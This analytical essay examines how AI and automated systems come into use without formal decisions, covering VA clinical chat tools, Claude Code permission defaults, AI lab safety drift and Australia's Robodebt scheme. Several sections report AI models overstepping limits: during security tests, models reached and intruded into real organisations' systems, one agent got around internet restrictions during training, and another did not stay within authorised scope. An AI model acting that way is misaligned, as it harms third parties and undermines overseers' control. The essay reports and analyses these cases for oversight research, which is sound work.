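The phrase "principal basis" is open to interpretation. OMB accepts in a footnote that AI can be used in a high-impact activity without being high-impact itself, if the decision does not rest mainly on its output. A doctor who has just examined a patient usually decides on treatment from the examination, so an AI-drafted note written afterward is arguably not the principal basis for that decision. This argument is weaker at the next appointment. If the draft left out an allergy and nobody noticed, a second doctor who has never met the patient may rely on the note when prescribing.

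Both halves of the argument also apply to the Scribe, whose drafts record an examination that a doctor has already done. It is therefore hard to read the definition as including the Scribe but excluding a chat tool that writes the same note. The Scribe captures patients' conversations, and privacy is one of the interests in OMB's definition. That would justify extra privacy rules for the Scribe, but not a lack of safety checks on a chat tool that works from a transcript of the same conversation.

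A likelier explanation is that agencies classify AI by its use. VA acquired the Scribe to write clinical notes, so anyone describing it for the inventory had to describe clinical work. The inventory lists VA GPT as a chat tool for all employees but does not specify what they use it for. Clinicians put it to clinical use through their prompts. OMB's definition would cover that use if the notes were a principal basis for treatment, but VA had no step that required anyone to identify and record it.

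No one seems to have formally argued for an exemption either. Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that VA's 2025 inventory listed 367 uses of AI, and that VA judged 215 of them high-impact and 152 not. VA put no uses in the separate category for those that were presumed high-impact but that an agency had decided were not.

OMB requires agencies to plan for reassessing an AI system after a "significant modification", which includes any change in the system's context, scope or purpose that makes earlier evaluations misleading. But agencies make those plans as part of the impact assessment for a high-impact use, and VA had no impact assessment of the chat tools to revisit when clinicians started writing notes with them.

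### What the label required

An agency with a high-impact use of AI must follow seven minimum practices or stop using the AI, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. The table compares these practices with what the inspectors found for the chat tools.

| Minimum practice | What the agency must do | What VA did for the chat tools |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for the results expected in real use, if necessary by querying the AI and checking its answers | Did not centrally evaluate prompts or the drafts they produced |
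| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefits, data and likely effects, have an independent colleague review them, and obtain the signature of the person accepting the risk | Did not require one |
| Monitoring | Review performance regularly and look for changes in how people use the AI | Had no means of measuring clinical use |
| Training | Train staff on the particular system and how they use it | Offered general training and tips |
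| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable | Relied on the individual user |
| Remedies | Where appropriate, give people affected a prompt human review and a chance to appeal | Could not tell which notes AI had drafted |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and take account of what they report | Hosted discussion sites but had no organised way to detect patterns |

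Someone must decide whether to sign the impact assessment, but nobody had to sign off on using VA GPT to write clinical notes. VA applied these safeguards to the Scribe while it was still a pilot, although OMB allows agencies to exempt some pilots.

When a system has a stated use, an agency can also measure its results. Another of VA's high-impact systems fills in answers on forms about veterans' exposure to toxic substances. According to VA's inventory, as reported by Military Times, the system was 98.12 per cent accurate, had helped with more than 181,000 forms and had saved about 54,600 hours of work, or 18 minutes a form. These are the department's own figures, and it is unclear whether 98 per cent accuracy is good enough for a veteran's claim. But people can at least dispute them, whereas VA had no comparable figures for notes written with the chat tools.

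### The comparison with a search engine

VA's leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were analogous to search engines, and they stressed the individual user's responsibility. This position has some merit, since a hospital does not write an impact assessment for every web search, and a doctor who copies bad advice from a website is at fault for not checking it. The inspectors called the analogy flawed because a search engine finds links, while a chat tool writes something new. The comparison was also odd because the tools could not search the web at the time of the review, although VA has since enabled web search in Copilot Chat.

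The difference matters most when a doctor checks the result. A doctor who follows a link can see who wrote the page, but she has to compare each sentence of a drafted note with the transcript or her memory of the visit to find an invented symptom. An omission is harder to find because nothing on the screen draws attention to it, and rereading the whole transcript would use up much of the time the tool saved.

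VA OIG cites a study of AI-written clinical documentation by Elham Asgari and colleagues that measured hallucinations (false material presented as fact) and omissions. The hallucination rate was 1.5 per cent, and the researchers considered 44 per cent of these errors major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The AI also omitted 3.5 per cent of sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17 per cent of those omissions were major.

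Even small error rates add up over a visit, which contains many sentences. Suppose that 20 of them are clinically relevant and that the AI omits each one independently at the study's rate. The chance of at least one major omission in a draft is then 1 − (1 − 0.035 × 0.17)^20, or about 11 per cent. Omissions may well cluster in difficult visits, in which case fewer drafts would be affected. The researchers also did not test VA's tools. Studies have found that error rates depend heavily on the prompt, so two VA doctors using the same tool could get notes of quite different quality. Without central testing, neither would know whose prompt was better.

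### No mention of AI in the safety reports

VA clinicians report medical errors and near misses through a system the department shares with the Defense Health Agency, part of the Department of Defense. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

The 180,000 reports cover anything that went wrong. They don't show how many AI-drafted notes somebody checked, so they can't establish that the chat tools had a clean record. The reporting system also had no category for AI. VA's National Center for Patient Safety had asked the Defense Health Agency in 2025 to add AI to the list of causes, but had not received a formal decision. The centre's AI lead told the inspectors that a safety manager might file an incident according to what happened to the patient, without recording that a chat tool had played a part.

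VA did not label AI-drafted notes, so nobody could go back and look for them. The probability of detecting a failure was likely close to zero. VA did not know that probability or the number of AI-drafted notes, and it needed both to put an upper bound on the failure rate.

People can mention AI in a report without a menu entry for it, so the inspectors' empty search makes it unlikely that clinicians often recognised AI errors and reported them as such. The search is much weaker evidence against incidents in which nobody knew that AI was involved. If AI drafts had contributed to 50 reported incidents, and each reporter had a one in fifty chance of knowing this and writing it down, the search would still have had a 36 per cent chance of finding nothing.

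The inspectors did not claim that AI had injured anyone. Task & Purpose noted that their January memo included no specific case of risk to patient safety, and their June report does not describe one. Inspector General Cheryl Mason says in WMAR-2 News' *As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns* that each medical professional was "kind of on their own" in deciding how and where to report a problem.

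VA's AI leaders had introduced the tools for clinical use without coordinating with the safety centre. The centre's AI lead recalled one meeting about AI with the office responsible for digital health, and further approaches that did not lead to a joint working group. This resembles a decision by oversight in the garbage can model, because the people who would have raised patient safety took no part in the choice. The AI teams were also small, with only three staff at the health service's National AI Institute.

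VA could have measured the tools' use and errors without waiting for incident reports. A few clinicians could have run the most popular shared prompts on transcripts whose contents they knew, then counted the invented details and omissions in the output. Staff could also have labelled AI drafts for a month, which would have shown roughly how many there were and let reviewers compare a sample with notes doctors wrote themselves.

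### Why leaders put access first

VA leaders told the inspectors that they had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to minimise unnecessary oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". VA leaders had also spoken in congressional hearings of a policy to "aggressively deploy" AI, according to U.S. Medicine.

They had some reason to believe that the White House wanted this. OMB told agencies to remove unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements, and to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of AI. But OMB meant trained, accountable officials who would first identify and assess those risks. A doctor who opens a chat box has not taken on that role, and she can't estimate an error rate of one in nine, let alone a lower one, from the few notes she has time to check. OMB also told agencies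 to manage risks in proportion to how large they expected them to be. Judging by the shared prompts, the chat tools were about as risky as the Scribe.

The argument for quick access is still good. Clinicians spend a lot of time on notes, and those outside VA want help too. Healthcare Today's *AI is helping doctors* (2026), an account of the medical regulator's latest workplace report, reports that doctors in Britain are increasingly using technology to work more efficiently and make time for patients. If VA had offered no approved tool, some of its staff would probably have pasted patients' details into public chatbots, as the caseworker in the benefits office did. It would also have been unreasonable to require a separate assessment for each of 79 clinical prompts.

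OMB does not require that, however. It encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, so VA could have assessed note drafting once and then given staff a few tested prompts. The inspectors worked similarly when they used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents for their review. They used structured prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, then checked the output against the originals.

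The case is mixed by the test set out at the start. People with authority approved the chat tools and their use with patient information, and they knew that clinicians were writing notes with them. Teaching staff to use the tools this way was closer to approval than saying nothing would have been. But no one with authority had settled which clinical uses were allowed, and the inspectors, in their first recommendation, asked the head of the health service to do so. Note drafting therefore came about largely by default conversion, with encouragement from the people who could have prevented it.

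### The department's reply and its April 2027 targets

After the January warning, a VA official told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians used AI only as a support tool and that VA staff always made the decisions about care. VA's Maryland health system gave WMAR-2 News almost the same statement. Reporters then asked whether clinicians had to verify AI-written text before using it in medical records or clinical decisions, and got no answer. The statement also doesn't settle whether the clinical use of these tools is high-impact, since under OMB's rules a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

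VA acted on some of the criticism. It gave the safety centre a place on a committee that assesses AI, and the centre planned to add an AI category to the next update of the reporting system. In May 2026 John Bartrum, then Under Secretary for Health, accepted the first of the three recommendations in principle and accepted the other two. The health service is supposed to define the permitted clinical uses, consider whether the chat tools need safeguards like the Scribe's, and include AI in its patient safety monitoring by April 2027.

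That date is two years after OMB's memorandum and 15 months after the first warning. The plan does not pause clinical use in the meantime. A pause might have driven some staff to unapproved tools, but there seems to be less reason for labelling of AI-drafted notes to wait for a full set of rules.

The plan includes penalties for inappropriate use. These may be necessary, but a doctor who finds an invented diagnosis in her own AI-drafted note would have to risk a penalty to report it. The Joint Commission, which accredits VA's medical facilities, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend that hospitals allow voluntary, blinded reports of AI problems. Without a similar option, the new AI category could stay nearly empty, largely for the same reasons as before.

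Some of the officials who have to meet the targets did not set them. According to Bureaucracy Times, Bartrum resigned effective 6 July, and VA's chief technology and AI officer had announced his departure in March. Robles (2026), in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*, reported in September that VA was planning to expand the Scribe gradually under a department-wide contract. If clinicians switch to it, more of VA's AI-written notes will come under the high-impact safeguards. But the Scribe drafts visit notes, and clinicians who want a summary of a patient's care will still have the chat tools.

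## AI agents: permission that widens with experience

A draft from one of VA's chat tools has no effect on a patient until a doctor copies it into the record. An AI agent can take that kind of step itself, because it has tools for running programs, changing files and sending messages. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent for programmers. When a programmer asks it to fix a bug, it reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

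Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve or reject each command and file change before it went ahead. Users could turn these permission prompts off, for one kind of command or for everything. Many who left them on developed what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue" and stopped paying close attention to what they approved.

### How permission grows

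Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. The first comes from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The second is a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, which the researchers could not link into sessions. Privacy rules kept them from reading the material themselves, so they had Claude, the company's own model, classify it.

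Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work to when it stops.

The rise in approval may partly reflect which users stayed. The chart covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. These users probably differ from those who try the product ten times and leave. Anthropic also notes that new users start with the prompts on, so some of the rise may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start.

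### Whether the checking lapsed or moved

Experienced users may have stopped checking, as the caseworkers in the benefits office did. Anthropic thinks these users have instead moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole and intervening when something goes wrong. An engineer who lets the agent finish and then reads the test results may well learn more than one who clicks "approve" forty times.

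The increase in interruptions is weaker support for this than it looks. Users who have approved everything in advance can stop the agent only by interrupting it, whereas those who approve each action can reject one. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people paid less attention. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input. In its sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent were to supply missing context or corrections, and 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, they correct the agent in about 3 turns out of every 100. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

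Human involvement was also lower on harder work. In the sample of single actions, a person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared to be irreversible, and a programmer can usually test code before releasing it.

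Better performance may justify some of the relaxation. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so the higher success rate is not independent evidence that the staff could safely intervene less.

None of these figures measures how often users notice a mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test of this, in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

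An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only 6 that it had allowed, so using both would have blocked 943, less than one percentage point more. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but had no codebase to lose, and people may be more careful with their employer's systems. Anthropic also sells the product, and says teams using the automated check complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Still, ordinary users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which suggests that habit plays a large part in approvals outside the experiment too.

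The experiment makes the rise from 20 to 40 per cent less alarming, since users who stopped approving each step gave up a check that was already weak. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so people seem to look harder when they can see the whole task. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, and the experiment did not test whether someone watching the whole task would catch a dangerous command.

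### When the supplier changes the default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Auto mode allows actions it classes as safe and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, instead of treating it as an inevitable result of greater capability. Anthropic made such a choice here, with more evidence than the FDA published for Elsa. Besides the experiment, Anthropic asked Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the check with synthetic dangerous actions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of these actions that it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

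The programmers' employers may not have decided anything. On a team plan, new sessions start in auto mode unless an administrator or the user has set something else. In October Anthropic said that administrators at larger customers would get an email before auto mode became their default. If an administrator doesn't read the email, the employer will start using auto mode without having considered it. With this change in the default, status quo bias favours letting the agent run rather than having it ask the user.

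Many users had already removed the old safeguard themselves. By June 2026, 62 per cent had used a mode that bypassed permission checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. An automated check is probably an improvement for these users. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and somebody at the employer has to decide which changes count as high-stakes.

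### Tests that everyone believed were isolated

Developers of agents can also keep trusting an arrangement because they have seen nothing go wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two firms they did have it, and neither firm knew.

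Ordinary checks by the firms could have revealed this, such as testing every connection before starting, watching the logs as the tests ran, or reading the records more thoroughly afterwards. But the targets were supposed to be fictional, so the tests seemed to pose little risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of records later. No complaint arrived either, because the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

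On 21 July OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. It began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April.

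That search had missed some records. In August, while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, so the clean record had been false for about six months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

The four incidents involved only seven test runs. If reviewers had read a random tenth of the records, they would have had about an even chance of picking at least one of the seven. If they had read one record in a hundred, the chance would have been about 7 per cent, and they would still have had to recognise what they were reading.

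Anthropic had approved the tests, but nobody had approved running them on the open internet. The incidents resemble the Ariane 5 failure more closely than default conversion, because people relied for months on an assumption about the environment that a test beforehand could have disproved. In default conversion, an institution comes to depend on the result for its decisions, and none had done so here.

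Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, partly because the models had described their targets as simulated. It later said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' statements, and it identified recklessness and biased reasoning in their behaviour. It still believed that properly isolated tests would have prevented the incidents.

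After the discovery, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal tests too. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. When outside tests resumed, the company asked its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. The isolation had previously been assumed, so this check added a decision before each test.

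### Vaughan's theory in AI laboratories

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to the drift that Vaughan found at NASA. It takes four mechanisms from research on organisational failure and illustrates them with the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

| Mechanism | How it produces drift | Where they see it in AI companies |
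|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Safety work looks like delay, and people who urge caution must prove their case | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from prior success | People treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety | Good benchmark results and earlier releases without incident |
| Structural secrecy | The division of work keeps warnings from people who could act on them | Separate safety, product and leadership teams |
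| Erosion of independent oversight | Regulators come to rely on the firms they regulate | Companies that write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

The July incidents fit parts of this well. A misunderstanding between a company and its contractor is an example of information failing to pass between organisations, and months of apparently uneventful testing gave false assurance. But "normalization" describes the incidents poorly, because NASA's engineers had seen the damaged seals and come to accept them, whereas nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had seen the open connection.

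Anthropic's account of its training contains a closer parallel, combining production pressure with warnings that people had learned to discount. By spring 2026, the company was creating practice tasks for reinforcement learning faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged some tasks as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Yet in April, before anyone knew of the incidents, the company had frozen all changes to these tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use and reinstated them only after repairs. It had also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It later wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations".

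The evidence on oversight is also mixed. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October six METR employees received company equipment and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. This arrangement strengthens oversight, although no law required Anthropic to grant the access.

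METR has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November under a separate agreement, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the company's public report understated how fast development was accelerating. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but conceded that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check.

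Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence is consistent with drift but that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers' resignations and repeated changes to safety policies could also come from organisations learning under difficult conditions. They acknowledge, too, that AI companies are much more aware of such risks than NASA was. Another limitation is that all three of their cases ended in disaster. To know how well the four mechanisms predict disaster, one would also need to study organisations that had them and avoided it.

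### Applying their test to a policy revision

They propose following a company's safety policies through successive revisions as a partial way to tell learning from drift. If the company is learning, they expect changes to follow new safety findings and thresholds to become more precise or stricter. If it is drifting, they expect changes to follow competitors' moves, the language to become more permissive, and provisions that adjust for competition to become entrenched.

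A recent revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, is a test of the drift account. The new version took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to reports that month in Semafor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*) and Transformer (*The end of voluntary pauses*). The change made the policy more permissive and tied it to competition, as the drift account predicts. But the new version also relied on published Risk Reports, which outsiders could dispute, as METR did with one in November.

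The revision was also an explicit decision. People with authority over the policy replaced it on a known date and published the result, so critics could see what the company had given up. Dropping a pledge because of competitors is closer to a deliberate trade-off, which Barkett and colleagues contrast with normalization. Years of releases without disaster may have made the trade-off easier to accept, but the policy's text can't show that, and one revision isn't enough to test a theory about a series of changes.

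The July review shows a weakness in the test. OpenAI's disclosure was both a safety finding and news from a competitor, so a researcher could justify filing Anthropic's response under either heading.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies have paused training rather than just explaining such failures and carrying on, which suggests that they have not fully normalised them. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to reveal a pause of this kind. OpenAI said that month that a significant number of its workloads would stay paused until they met new security requirements. In September it paused again after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training.

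These pauses are evidence against the claim that companies always give in to commercial pressure, but all of them followed failures, and they covered only part of the companies' work. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company may also find it easier to pause when its main rival has just done so.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence against the theory. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Managers who treated earlier successful releases as proof of safety would have been more likely to explain those test results away.

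The terms for ending a pause matter as much as the pause itself. NASA's launch constraint on the O-rings stopped no flights because a manager kept waiving it. Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August, with new monitoring in the riskier parts, and kept some tasks suspended until someone had reviewed them or a better monitor was ready. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said in September that it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which leaves OpenAI to judge when that condition is met.

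## Robodebt and stalled pilots: cases the account does not explain

Automated systems can also do great harm after a government has formally decided to use them. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, that demanded money back from welfare recipients who often owed nothing. Officials proposed the scheme in writing, a minister authorised work on it and a Cabinet committee approved it, so default conversion does not explain how it came into use. Default conversion also does not explain why institutions never come to depend on many tools that staff have piloted or could easily use.

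### How averaging invents a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Human Services had long compared the earnings people declared with the annual totals their employers sent to the tax office. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined what changed, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. Before Robodebt, a mismatch only started an inquiry. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment.

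Under Robodebt, recipients received an automated instruction to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period under review and treated each share as the person's earnings for that fortnight.

A hypothetical student works full time from July to December, earning $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. From January to June she studies, has no job and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 in a fortnight. Her wages for the tax year are $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

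| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, July to December | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, January to June | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | $500 | $75 |
| Benefit due over those 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $975 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,525 |

Robodebt could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the demand to $6,077.50. The employer's figure is correct and the student declared her earnings honestly. The whole debt comes from moving half her wages into months when she had none.

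Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have cleared this student if her employer had reported that she left in December, because the system would then have spread her wages over only the first 13 fortnights. But employers did not have to give the tax office dates more exact than the financial year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

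### Who approved it, and what they had been told

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 Human Services put the idea to ministers in a document that said legislation would be needed. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February and authorised the two departments to develop the proposal.

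By 3 March the draft for Cabinet said no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and claimed the way officials assessed income would not change. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the proposal on 25 March. The government expected the package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly by pursuing about 867,000 possible overpayments.

Human Services then ran pilots, in which only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The Royal Commission's report, as extracted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, calls this result "alarming", because it implied that about 60 per cent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. Human Services released the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots,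 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. Its officers had previously reviewed that many files in a year. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

The pilots resemble others that measured speed and were taken as proof of readiness, but people with authority approved the scheme before it went into general use. By the test set out at the start, Robodebt was a decision, though a bad one. However, officials had removed the averaging method from the document that the Cabinet committee approved. The committee's members arguably never approved averaging, although the officials who wrote the document knew that the savings depended on it.

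The scheme's errors were public early on, so a clean record cannot explain why it continued. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and one had reported a young man's suicide. Tribunal members set debts aside because an average could not prove what a person had earned. Human Services corrected those cases and kept averaging for everyone else. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers quoted him against their critics. In August 2018 outside solicitors sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, and the department left it in draft.

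The government stopped raising debts on averages alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaging could not support them. It later agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the first class action paid people about $112 million in 2022. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation. The whole settlement was worth $548.5 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), and the court approved it in June 2026. SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered, so the compensation averages $3,800 each.

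Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims* (2025) put the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. The refunds and both settlements come to about A$1.4 billion, so the total presumably also includes debts the government cancelled before anyone paid them.

### "Nobody decided" as an excuse

People who did decide to adopt a system can use a theory of adoption without a decision to avoid responsibility. Someone could describe Robodebt as an old practice that computers gradually took over while each department relied on the other. It would then sound much like the benefits office, and no one in particular would be to blame. Ministers said something close to this in early 2017 when they claimed that the system had not changed, which the Royal Commission called a falsehood.

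The claim was persuasive partly because averaging had a history. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, found that officers had long used averaging as a last resort when they had looked for better information and found none. Two officials who worked on Robodebt honestly believed that having a computer apply it to people who had not replied was no different in principle. Their belief fits the idea of function creep quite well, because a fallback for difficult files came to be applied to anyone who missed a letter, and people used to the fallback did not recognise the change.

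Other officials knew more. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told Social Services staff in February 2015 that the revised proposal would not involve averaging, and he deleted the reference to averaging from the Cabinet document. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer them for prosecution, because some of their most important admissions could not be used in a criminal court. It found that the other four people it investigated, including Morrison, had not acted corruptly.

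The two inquiries disagreed about how much Morrison should have noticed. The Royal Commission reasoned that he had signed a document saying the law had to change, then taken another to Cabinet saying it did not, so he should have asked why. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought the difference would not have struck him. His portfolio had 51 proposals in that budget, and the committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, working mainly from summaries. Departments often changed their views as they developed a proposal, and ministers treated the final version as an assurance that the departments had settled their differences. If Morrison had asked, officials would probably have told him that Social Services now understood better how the scheme complied with the law.

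The inquiries disagree partly because they applied different standards. The Royal Commission considered a minister's duty to Cabinet, and the later inquiry considered personal honesty, so Morrison could have failed in his duty without being corrupt. But the later inquiry also rejected the view that he should have realised the proposal was misleading. Its argument about what he would have been told if he had asked is stronger than its argument about whether he should have asked. Even a wrong answer to a direct question would have come from a named official, who would have had to explain why the legal advice no longer applied.

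In 2021 Justice Murphy of the Federal Court wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but that little in the material before him showed they knew the scheme was unlawful. He thought one should usually choose a "stuff-up (even a massive one)" over a conspiracy as the explanation. That was a fair reading of the evidence he had, but the later inquiries found that officials had deliberately misled colleagues and the Ombudsman.

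Default conversion describes how a use began and leaves open who is to blame. To apply the label, an investigator must first look for a decision and find none, then establish who had the authority to make one and what they knew. In Robodebt, investigators found a minister's signature, legal advice and a Cabinet approval. Where investigators find no decision, the person who should have made one can still be at fault for leaving the matter alone.

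An institution could still misuse the account, because it holds most of the records that could disprove its story. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme used compulsory powers to obtain more than 958,000 documents from the government. An outsider with a few press releases could easily have mistaken Robodebt for drift. One of the Commission's recommendations would make such misuse harder by requiring an agency that chooses not to finalise a draft legal opinion to record that choice and its reasons within three months.

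### Tools that stall

Human Services went ahead with Robodebt despite a bad pilot, but many AI projects stop even after a good one. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that 60 per cent of organisations had evaluated generative AI systems built for specific business tasks, 20 per cent had piloted one, and 5 per cent had put one into production. On those figures, about one in four organisations that ran a pilot reached production. The 95 per cent failure rate for pilots reported in headlines wrongly included the 80 per cent of organisations that never ran one.

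Even one in four is a rough estimate. Project NANDA drew on interviews at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses collected at industry conferences, and public accounts of some 300 projects. It relied on individuals' reports of success and looked for a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that staff used every day without such a gain could therefore count as a failure, even though daily use is what matters for default conversion.

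Low conversion rates are a problem for any claim that a successful pilot usually leads to dependence. But the same report found that workers at more than 90 per cent of companies said they regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only about 40 per cent of companies had bought an official chatbot subscription. Staff took up tools they could open in a browser while the formal projects stalled.

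*Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large public school system that did not reach general use. One estimates young children's body measurements from photographs so that schools can refer some of them for a proper health check. The team collected data at one school and had an early model within two months. Extending data collection took more than six further months, because each additional site had to agree to access and the school calendar limited visits.

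The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Internal reviewers would not allow wider use until the team had settled who could see a child's risk score, how to avoid stigmatising labels, where schools would refer children and how long to keep the recordings. The reviewers also wanted the tool checked against existing screening.

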